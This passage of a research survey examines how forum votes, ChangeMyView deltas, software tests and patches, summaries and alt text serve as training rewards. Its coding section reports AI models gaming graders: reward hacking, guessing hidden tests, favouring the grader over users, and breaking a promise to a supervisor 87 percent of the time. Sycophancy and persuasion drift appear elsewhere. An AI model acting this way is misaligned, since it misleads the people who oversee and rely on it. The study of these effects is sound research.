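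Most of the mined pairs came from Stack Exchange, which has little in common with moral judgments or summaries of Reddit posts. The gain therefore suggests that votes and reverts contain some general information about which texts people prefer.

That information seems coarse. The researchers got better results when they replaced each comparison between two texts with a separate judgment of each one. If answer A had ranked above answer B, the model now learned that A labeled "GOOD" beats A labeled "BAD", and that B labeled "BAD" beats B labeled "GOOD". With 500 pairs from the new task, this version was on average 5 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the gap was 2 points.

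They suspected that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed ranking, then has to unlearn it when the new task ranks texts differently. To test this, they trained models on a scrambled version of an arbitrary ranking of symbols, then on the ranking itself. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more slowly the models learned the second. With enough scrambling, the models did worse than ones with no earlier training. A detailed ranking learned from voters can therefore interfere with learning a different one that designers want, though more labels for the new task reduce the harm.

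Models first trained only to score the better of two texts higher did well when they had few labels for the new task, but eventually fell behind models that had skipped this step. Combining the comparisons with likelihood training on the better texts gave consistent gains, although likelihood training did not help on its own. Askell and colleagues suggest that comparisons alone tend to teach a model trivial features, such as length or how often certain tokens appear.

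### What influences voters

How many votes a comment gets depends partly on the votes it already has. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated this effect from the quality of the comments by giving randomly chosen comments on a social news site an upvote or a downvote as soon as they appeared. The upvote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final scores by 25 percent on average.

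Taylor (2013), in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the downvotes had no lasting effect on average because some users corrected them while others added more downvotes. The upvotes led the same groups of users to give a larger share of upvotes and did not seem to attract a more positive kind of voter, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

The pattern was different on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked their scores four days later. Not counting the researchers' own votes, an upvote raised posts' final scores by 11 percent on average but did not reliably raise comments' scores. A downvote lowered comments' scores by 37 percent.

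These averages are uncertain because a few comments get enormous scores, and some of the researchers' other tests did find a gain for upvoted comments. The large effect of downvotes may arise because Reddit ranks comments by score, so a downvoted comment moves down the page, where fewer people see it. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time. On Reddit, a single early downvote could decide which of two comments is labeled "better".

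Position and length matter on Stack Exchange too. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analyzed votes in 250 of its communities. Voters tended to choose answers that appeared near the top of the page, made up a large share of the text, or had been accepted by the asker. An answer was also more likely to receive votes after it was accepted than before. Askell and colleagues' formula therefore counts acceptance twice, because it adds a point for acceptance and also counts the votes that acceptance attracts.

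These patterns grew stronger as the number of answers increased. Readers may compare answers less carefully when there are many, or late voters may differ from early ones. Burghardt and colleagues consider both explanations possible.

It is hard to fully separate the effect of an answer's position on votes from the effect of its quality, since good answers rise to the top. A change in Stack Exchange's rules allows a cleaner comparison. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and then it switched to random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) uses this switch as a natural experiment on how position affects votes. Before the switch, early answers had an advantage even when scores were tied.

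### Correcting for early comments

Early comments have more time to collect votes. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), corrects for this by pairing two comments on the same Reddit post only if the one with the higher score came later. The later comment presumably scored higher because readers liked it more. The dataset contains 385,000 pairs from 18 forums, on subjects from baking to law.

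The rule does not remove the influence of existing votes. Reddit scores are public, so a lucky upvote can still help a late comment overtake an early one. The dataset's creators warn that people might choose differently if they could not see the scores, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

The rule also means that the first comment on a post can only be the worse one in a pair. A reward model might therefore learn to favor signs that a comment was posted late, such as a reference to "the other answers", even though these signs have nothing to do with quality.

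A model with 3 billion parameters trained on all 18 forums predicted the preferred comment 72 to 73 percent of the time. Its accuracy on individual forums ranged from 65 to 80 percent. The creators advise against training on one forum, such as cooking, and testing on an unrelated one, such as cars, because accuracy will be poor. The reason may be that the subjects differ or that voters in each forum look for different things.

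### A reward model trained on upvotes alone

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested how far upvotes alone could take a reward model. They trained a model with 220 million parameters on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, teaching it to give higher scores to answers with more upvotes. They then trained further versions with extra comparisons:

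- a real answer to the question over an answer to a related question
- a ChatGPT answer written with relevant documents over one written without them
- a correct answer over a copy with believable errors added
- an answer based on relevant documents over one based on irrelevant documents
- a combination of the two top-voted answers over answers with fewer votes

The table shows how the models did on three tests. The WebGPT score is the percentage of answer pairs on which the model agreed with OpenAI's raters. The ranking test mixed the real answers to a Stack Exchange question with about 40 answers to related questions. Always putting the top-voted answer first would score 100, and always putting it second would score 50. The last column gives the percentage agreement with raters who compared chatbots' answers on 500 difficult research questions.

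| Training data or rule | WebGPT | Ranking | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | 56.7 | 15.0 | not tested |
| Upvotes alone | 51.1 | 31.2 | 38.3 |
| Upvotes and off-topic answers | 55.7 | 64.3 | 34.2 |
| The above and answers with documents | 57.6 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| Upvotes and all five additions | 58.1 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

On the WebGPT pairs, the model trained on upvotes alone did barely better than guessing and worse than always picking the longer answer. The additions helped only modestly, and even a 7-billion-parameter version that also learned from GPT-4's scores reached just 61.3 percent accuracy.

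Off-topic answers made a much larger difference to the ranking test. People on Stack Exchange choose among answers to the same question, nearly all of them on topic, so their votes can't teach a model that an excellent answer to a different question is useless. Jeon and colleagues described this problem, in which a choice is informative only about the options a person had.

On the research questions, the model trained on upvotes alone agreed with raters on 38.3 percent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model systematically favored answers that people liked less. Raters preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's 94 percent of the time, but the model agreed with them on only 28 percent of those pairs. It also gave low scores to ChatGPT's answers to Stack Exchange questions, although raters preferred these to the top-voted human answer 57 percent of the time.

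Rosset and colleagues blame differences in style, noisy votes and the lack of off-topic answers in the training data. The lack of off-topic answers cannot explain the result on the research questions, because adding such answers lowered agreement to 34.2 percent. Agreement rose above 50 percent only in versions also trained on answers by ChatGPT. This suggests the model had trouble with a kind of text that Stack Exchange users had never voted on.

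These results fit those of Askell and colleagues better than they seem to, because their small models did not gain from votes either, and their large ones gained only after further training on labels for the new task. Rosset and colleagues tested a small model without that further training. A larger model alone would probably not have helped much. Rosset and colleagues also tested a public reward model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on Stack Exchange, and it agreed with WebGPT's raters 56.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than the length rule.

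### Labels for changing someone's mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When an argument changes the poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. Unlike an upvote, a delta comes with an explanation, but it shows only that the argument persuaded someone, which does not make the argument true or balanced.

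Deltas also vary in strength. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from modified views and from concessions, in which the poster grants a good point without really changing position, but all three can earn the same delta. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) reports that only about 1 percent of replies get a delta, so a reply without one is not necessarily a bad argument.

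Timing affects deltas as well as votes. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) found that the first two people to challenge a post were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early challengers did better even among people new to the forum, so their advantage can't be due only to experienced users replying first. Later challengers may also do worse because the poster has already changed position and has less left to concede.

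Successful replies also used more words that were absent from the original post, included links more often, and avoided very intense language. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of this caused people to change their minds. A reward model trained on deltas would probably learn these features anyway, because training requires only that they predict the label.

Readers can also upvote replies on ChangeMyView, and model developers have used those votes. The forum was on Askell and colleagues' list, and it supplies about 11 percent of the pairs in Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset meant to measure helpfulness. Since the forum asks people to take the other side, most replies in these pairs, preferred or not, argue against the poster. Someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed subject, however, may want to hear both sides.

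*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) compares a model's responses before and after training on harmless examples of persuasion. Before training, the model usually gave balanced responses that acknowledged several views. Afterward, it often took a firm position and tried to persuade the user. The rate at which it argued for clearly harmful claims rose from 0 to 4 percent. The experiment did not compare deltas with other labels, so it suggests a risk of training on persuasive text rather than an effect of the forum.

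### Biases in labels from paid raters

Paid raters follow the designers' instructions and usually judge answers without seeing other people's votes, but their labels have biases too. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the WebGPT raters' labels with labels based on Stack Exchange votes. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning.

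| | WebGPT raters | Stack Exchange votes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy after balancing for length | 52.6% | 61.9% |
| Average answer length before reinforcement learning | 100 tokens | 203 tokens |
| Average answer length afterward | 230 tokens | 257 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% |

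Stack Exchange voters favored longer answers slightly more than the paid raters did, but only with the raters' labels did almost all of the increase in reward come from writing longer answers. The comparison exaggerates this difference because answers in the Stack Exchange experiment were already close to the length limit.

For a fairer test, the researchers removed pairs until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. The reward model trained on votes still predicted preferences fairly well, while the accuracy of the one trained on the paid raters' labels fell almost to chance. Reinforcement learning with the balanced votes produced answers averaging only 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them to the standard system's answers 57 percent of the time. In this case, the votes contained more usable information besides length than the paid raters' labels did.

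The labels favored the longer answer in only 56 percent of pairs, but the reward models learned a strong preference for length because length was easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues found that the models had low confidence on most training pairs and that their confident predictions mostly followed length. When the researchers skipped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a longer target length, language models acting as judges rated the results about as highly as those of ordinary training, though these judges may have favored long answers themselves.

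Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found similar amplification of other features. They studied length, lists, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of it while changing as little else as possible. They then compared four reward models' choices with those of human judges.

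In 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models, when only one answer used a list, the people labeling the data chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. On the rewritten answers, where little else differed, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so the reward models favored features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

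Lists were an exception. People favored them about as much as the reward models did, so a reward model's preference for lists is not necessarily an error. The data also don't show why the raters chose as they did. Someone may prefer a technical answer for its precision rather than its jargon.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases by adding training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose for sycophancy, from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, and for lists, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favored either feature more than people did.

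A correction can also affect features it doesn't target. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model using a reward model and a penalty for long responses. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason for the higher confidence is that expressing doubt takes extra words.

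Developers could easily miss such a change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and developers often test a corrected reward model only on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can guarantee success, even if the true quality of every response is known. Reinforcement learning moves a model toward responses that may be rare or absent in the test set, so the same corrected reward model can improve one starting model and introduce a new bias into another.

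They surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, then measuring its length, confidence and sycophancy as well as its accuracy. Singhal and colleagues' success with balanced votes does not fully meet that standard, because they measured length and simulated preferences but not whether the shorter answers were more overconfident or flattering.

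These features are often linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Penalizing length could therefore encourage a model to side with the user, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

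## Software patches and tests used as grading signals

Code seems easier to judge than a forum answer, because a computer can run it and check the result. Many software projects already include tests, short programs that do this. Model developers have used these tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. Some have instead rewarded models for matching the *patch*, the changes a programmer made to fix a problem. Programmers wrote these tests and patches for their own projects, so a model's reward can depend on their choices that have little to do with whether the model solved the problem.

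### How a bug report becomes a task

The benchmark introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem comes from an issue and the pull request that resolved it, in four steps:

1. Split the pull request into the patch and the tests that came with it.
2. Restore the project's code to its state before the patch.
3. Give the model the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and ask it to fix the problem.
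4. Run the tests on the model's version.

Some of the tests failed before the programmer's patch and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is fixed. Others passed both times and check that nothing else broke. A model has to pass all of them. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems.

Training usually bases the reward on the same all-or-nothing rule, as in *SWE-Master* (2026). Rewarding the share of tests passed would give partial credit, but *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that share unreliable. One programmer may check a feature with a single hard test and another with a hundred trivial ones, so the share partly reflects the programmer's testing style.

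People write issues for colleagues who know the project and can ask questions, so issues, like commit messages, can leave out what those colleagues already know. The programmer who fixes the problem then writes tests to confirm that this particular fix works and to catch the problem if it comes back. Neither the person who wrote the issue nor the programmer has much reason to think about other correct solutions.

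### A correct solution that fails

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reports that a function accepts an option called "copy" but ignores it, and asks whether they are missing something. The user doesn't say what should happen instead.

The project's developers decided to phase the option out. Their test uses the option and checks for a warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". They settled on this wording while discussing the pull request, which the model can't see. Three reasonable responses to the issue would get these rewards:

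| Model's response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Make the option work | 0, because no warning appears |
| Warn in other words that the option has no effect | 0, because the wording differs |
| Give the developers' exact warning | 1 |

When a test requires specific wording that the model was never shown, that wording is hidden context, like a radiologist's knowledge of an earlier scan. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) argues that such a test is a fair check on the project's own code but a wrong reward, because it passes or fails solutions based on information the model never had.

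Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at this task and one happens to use the developers' wording. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The matching attempt gets +3.87 and the others each get −0.26. Training therefore makes the other 15 solutions less likely, even if they are correct. If no attempt matches, all 16 get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task.

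Learning one warning message helps little on other tasks. But if many tests check details that the issues don't mention, some habits will raise a model's score repeatedly. The model might learn to follow each project's usual wording and naming, which most users would welcome. It might also learn to recall the original patch or guess what the hidden tests check, which doesn't help a user with a new problem.

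### How many tests are too strict

For its 2024 review, OpenAI had 93 programmers examine 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems, with three people judging each one. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent for vague issue descriptions. OpenAI filtered out 68.3 percent after counting other faults too. These rates are probably too high, because a serious objection from any one of the three reviewers was enough to flag a problem.

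OpenAI released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 percent on the new set and 16 percent on the original. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from a larger share of easy problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this set too. It reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

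- **Tests that enforce unstated details (35.5 percent):** In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, so a solution that uses another name fails.
- **Tests that cover unstated features (18.8 percent):** One pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and its tests check all three. The model gets a description of only one.
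- **Other faults (5.1 percent).**

OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. If the other 362 problems were sound, it would be about 16 percent. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems are invalid, and said this depends partly on how far reviewers rely on a project's own conventions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. The share of overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified is therefore uncertain, but probably well below the share in the original benchmark.

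Models can pass some overly strict tests by remembering the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this option around that version, followed by "Hidden tests will check new behavior." For some problems, all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original patch or exact details of the issue, which they had learned from their training text.

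OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark also drawn from project histories, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken in one review, and engineers found 34.1 percent in another. In one task described by The Decoder, the instructions specify a single space, but the hidden test requires two. According to OpenAI, the problem arises because people created the issues and pull requests to work together, often through long discussions, and wrote the tests to validate one specific change.

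### How many tests are too weak

A programmer who has just written a patch may test only the cases that come to mind. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which a patch must make the plotting library seaborn handle missing data in two inputs, x and y. The programmer's test covers only the case where both have missing values. One AI-written patch passed this test but stopped with an error when only x had missing values. Yu and colleagues generated extra tests and found that 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those problems.

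*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 percent of the previously passing patches failed. New tests also showed that 29.6 percent behaved differently from the programmer's patch. They inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6 percent to be certainly wrong, so a difference in behavior is often not clear evidence of a mistake.

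That makes a higher estimate in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) harder to interpret. Its strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In one case, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a password to text. The programmer's patch did this, but the original test did not check for it. A model wrote the new tests with the programmer's patch as a guide. The researchers had the model loosen tests that were tied too closely to that patch, but some rejections may still reflect the programmer's choices.

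Weak tests also make training less effective. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compares two training runs on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with strengthened tests. The model trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other never scored above 55.5 in 350 steps. The original tests made training look faster because some patches earned full reward without fixing the bug. By step 250, 40.9 percent of tasks had been retired as mastered in the run with the original tests, compared with 29.0 percent in the run with the strengthened tests.

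Maintainers also care about things that tests don't usually check, such as whether code is easy to read and follows the project's style. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without telling them who or what had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 percent of a set of human patches that the projects had merged, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. Their reasons ranged from poor style to not fixing the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not apply to current models.

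### Rewarding similarity to the programmer's patch

Running tests requires a working copy of each project, which can be hard to set up. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided this by comparing the text of the model's patch with the programmer's. The model gets −1 if its answer has the wrong format. Otherwise it gets a score between 0 and 1 from a standard Python tool, which computes

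2M / T

where M is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two texts and T is their combined length.

Suppose a program crashes when it averages an empty list, and the programmer adds the line `if n == 0: return 0`. The equivalent line `if not n: return 0` scores 0.81, while `if n == 0: return 1`, which gives the wrong answer, scores 0.95. ROUGE has the same weakness when it compares a summary with a reference. *SWE-RL* acknowledges that the reward may discourage a model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

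Even so, Wei and colleagues' training improved a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 5.4 to 34.8 percent when it was told which files to edit and given one attempt. Much of the gain came from learning the required format, which the original model got right only 12.2 percent of the time. But a version trained on example solutions learned the format equally well and solved only 29.6 percent of the problems, so the similarity reward probably also taught the model something about fixing bugs.

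Rewarding only exact copies of the programmer's patch worked less well. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training because programmers can fix the same problem in many ways.

The two kinds of reward favor different choices that the programmer made:

| Programmer's choice | Effect on the similarity reward | Effect on the test reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an error message | Matching it raises the score slightly | Decisive if a test checks it |
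| Name of a new function | Matching it raises the score slightly | Decisive if a test uses it |
| Layout and comments | Matching them raises the score | Usually none |
| Other fixes in the same pull request | Matching them raises the score | Decisive if the tests cover them |
| Handling of untested cases | Matching it raises the score | None |

The similarity reward thus gives a little credit for matching nearly any of the programmer's choices, while the test reward depends only on the few that the tests check. Similarity might help a model learn the style that maintainers want, but Wei and colleagues judged success by tests, so their results don't show whether it did. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that rewards based on running code remain the dominant kind and warns that code similar to the reference may still be wrong.

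Models can also learn habits from the way researchers assemble the data. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues showed the model only the files that the programmer had changed. The model learned to edit every file it saw, so they added relevant files that the programmer had not changed. This habit was not carry-over, because it came from the researchers' choice of files and not from what the programmers wanted.

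### Satisfying the tests or the user

When a wrong patch passes a weak test, the model may have made an honest mistake. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which a model actively exploits the grading, for instance by finding the original patch on the internet. Both earn the same reward, so a passing score doesn't show which one happened.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions, in order to detect models that exploit tests. A model that follows the instructions will fail, so any pass means that the model put the tests first. But a user who supplies both might reasonably want the tests to take priority, so a pass alone doesn't show that the model was seeking reward.

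Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated what a grader rewards from what users or developers want. They define *reward-seeking* as a model basing its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is pursuing a purpose rather than copying text that served it, so they changed the model's beliefs and checked whether its behavior changed to match.

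They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, which described graders as rewarding one way of writing a list in Python and users as preferring another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If f is the first way of writing the list, the measure is

(rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

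A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Changing only the grader's preference would give an ambiguous result, because a model might infer that users want the same thing.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It reports results for three harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. Later stages sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

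The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. When the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, the late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9 percent of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

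These results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to satisfy its grader rather than the people it is supposed to serve. They do not show that tests from real projects cause this, because the experiments varied beliefs about coding style and honesty, not the origin or quality of the tests used in training. A model could learn to satisfy any kind of grader. Tests that check unstated details might add to the problem, since guessing what the grader checks is then one of the few ways to pass.

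The closest evidence about tests comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Those models had learned to cheat deliberately, while a model trained on a project's weak tests may earn rewards for wrong patches without looking for a way to cheat.

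## Filtering, rewriting and replacing found text

A model may share a habit with its training text without having learned it there. Researchers can test the cause by changing the targets, retraining the same kind of model and checking whether its behavior changes. In the radiology experiment, researchers deleted mentions of earlier scans from the training reports, and after retraining, the model almost stopped mentioning them.

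A perfect experiment would keep every source and remove only the suspected mark from the targets. Real experiments change other things too, and each of these could be the true cause of the result:

| Intervention | What researchers do | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop pairs with poor targets | Amount of data, topics, difficulty |
| Rewriting | Edit the text and keep what it describes | Length, style, level of detail |
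| Replacing | Have paid writers or a model produce new text | The writers' skill, instructions and purposes |

### Filtering out inconsistent summaries

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) argues that people want different things from a highlight or an introduction than from a summary, and that models trained on highlights and introductions learn to write a pitch for the article. One CNN/DailyMail target in the paper reads only "Bachelorette spoiler alert."

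To remove such targets, they scored every pair in CNN/DailyMail, XSum and XL-Sum with three programs. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in the summary and the article, BARTScore estimates how probable the summary is given the article, and DAE checks whether the article supports the grammatical relations between the summary's words. The researchers dropped any pair in the bottom quarter on at least one score, which left 53 to 58 percent of each dataset.

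They then trained the same small model, BART-base, on all the pairs, on the filtered pairs, and on a random selection of the same size. The random selection shows what happens when a model simply trains on less data. These are the results for XSum, where higher is better in every column:

| Training pairs | BARTScore | DAE | ROUGE on word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.452 | 0.420 | 21.78 |
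| Random 58% | −2.386 | 0.413 | 20.27 |
| Filtered 58% | −2.383 | 0.447 | 21.50 |

Filtering improved BARTScore, but the random selection improved it almost as much, so that gain probably came from using less data. Only the DAE result is clearly due to the filter. Guo and colleagues take the random selection's gain as further evidence that flawed pairs do harm, but a random selection contains about the same share of flawed pairs as the full dataset.

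Even that result is somewhat circular, because DAE also helped to choose the training pairs. No people judged the summaries, and a measure of how informative they were, not used in the filtering, rose only from 0.0732 to 0.0738.

The filter also discards useful text. The researchers call one XL-Sum target inconsistent because of details like these: it says the company First Milk may cut 30 jobs at a creamery in Pembrokeshire and another in the Lake District, while the article mentions 10 jobs in Haverfordwest and 20 in Aspatria, Cumbria. A reader who adds the numbers and knows some geography can confirm most of the target, although the company's name comes from outside the article. Because the method always removes the lowest quarter on each score, CNN/DailyMail lost 46 percent of its pairs even though it scored as the most consistent dataset on all three programs.

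### Filtering by loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, used the model's own loss to find bad targets. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword and found that 35 percent contained facts that weren't in the source. For example, the headline for a sentence announcing a new Microsoft system added that it would be available on Thursday. Headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

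Loss has no upper limit, so a few such headlines can have a large influence on training. A model can lower its loss on them only by giving some probability to made-up details. Loss truncation avoids this in three steps:

1. Train on all the pairs in the usual way until the losses become informative.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that a chosen fraction c of them exceed.
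3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above the cutoff.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let TV be the total variation distance between human text and the model's text, which runs from 0, when nobody could tell them apart, to 1, when an ideal judge always could. Then

TV² ≤ ½ KL + 2c + c²

where KL is the model's excess loss, as defined earlier, on the targets that remain. Suppose a model matches 90 percent of human headlines perfectly and gives the other 10 percent no probability at all. Its true distance from human text is 0.1. With nothing dropped, KL is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing. With the bad tenth dropped, KL is zero and the formula guarantees a distance of at most 0.46.

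In their main experiment, however, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6. The last two terms then add up to 1.56, and since TV cannot exceed 1, the guarantee rules nothing out. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. The new system averaged 3.79, the journalists' headlines 3.63, and an ordinary model that searched for likely headlines 3.51. But the new system also filtered its output: it generated many headlines and chose from the 10% with the lowest loss. The comparison didn't include an ordinary model with the same filter, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the training. Without the filter, loss truncation raised a quality score based on human judgments from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88.

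Loss is a poor guide to carry-over because it measures how hard text is to predict. If most TL;DRs on a forum end with a question, a model soon learns to predict the question, and the filter keeps it. A journalist's joke about a wall that Berlin can't quite demolish is hard to predict, so the filter is likely to drop it. *Guarding Text Generation Models against Data Noise with Error Norm Truncation* (2023) similarly points out that text can have a low probability because many continuations were possible, rather than because it is bad.

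Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, checked this on five datasets. After one pass through the data, targets with unsupported names, numbers or dates had a higher average loss than the others in every dataset, but the two groups' losses overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. On XSum, the unsupported details themselves were, if anything, easier to predict than the supported ones, with a loss of 0.95 compared with 1.35. BBC reporters may add the same kinds of detail so regularly that a model learns to predict them. Loss truncation reduced the share of XSum outputs with an unsupported detail only from 76.9 to 72.6 percent.

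Another dataset pairs medical abstracts from the Cochrane database with summaries written by experts. The summaries often include the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date. The experts took the date from context that the abstracts don't include, so models trained on these pairs learned to write the phrase with wrong dates.

When the researchers dropped only the sentences with unsupported details, they kept 3,479 of the 3,568 training pairs, and the share of outputs with unsupported details fell from 69.3 to 42.1 percent. Dropping every pair that contained such a sentence reduced the share a little further, to 37.1 percent, but left only 245 pairs.

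### Rewriting the text that describes images

Web pages can give each image a short text alternative, called *alt text*, for people who cannot see it. The World Wide Web Consortium advises that this text convey the image's meaning and intent, which doesn't always require a literal description. The alt text for a portrait on a news page may reasonably give only the names of the subject and the photographer.

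Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learned from pairs of web images and alt text. These models take text as input and produce an image, so the purposes people wrote the alt text for affect what the models learn words to mean. If captions rarely describe where things are, a model gets little training in what "near" means. Stable Diffusion put the pineapple on the pizza when asked for a pizza near a pineapple.

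Segalis, Valevski and colleagues tested whether better captions would help in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023). They collected a short and a detailed description of each of 100 images, trained a captioning model on these descriptions, and used it to write new captions for 10 million photos. They then trained Stable Diffusion further on the photos with the new captions. To control for the extra training and the choice of images, they trained a second copy on the same photos with the original alt text.

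The table gives the results. FID measures how far the generated images, as a group, are from real ones, so lower is better. The last two columns give the percentage of images that people judged to follow the prompt and have no major deformities.

| Further training | FID | Success on everyday scenes | Success on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.87 | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| Photos with alt text | 17.53 | 33.4% | 13.2% |
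| Photos with new captions | 14.84 | 48.1% | 22.1% |

The alt-text copy improved little or not at all, so most of the gain must have come from the captions. This is stronger evidence than the filtering experiments provide, because the images stayed the same and people judged the results.

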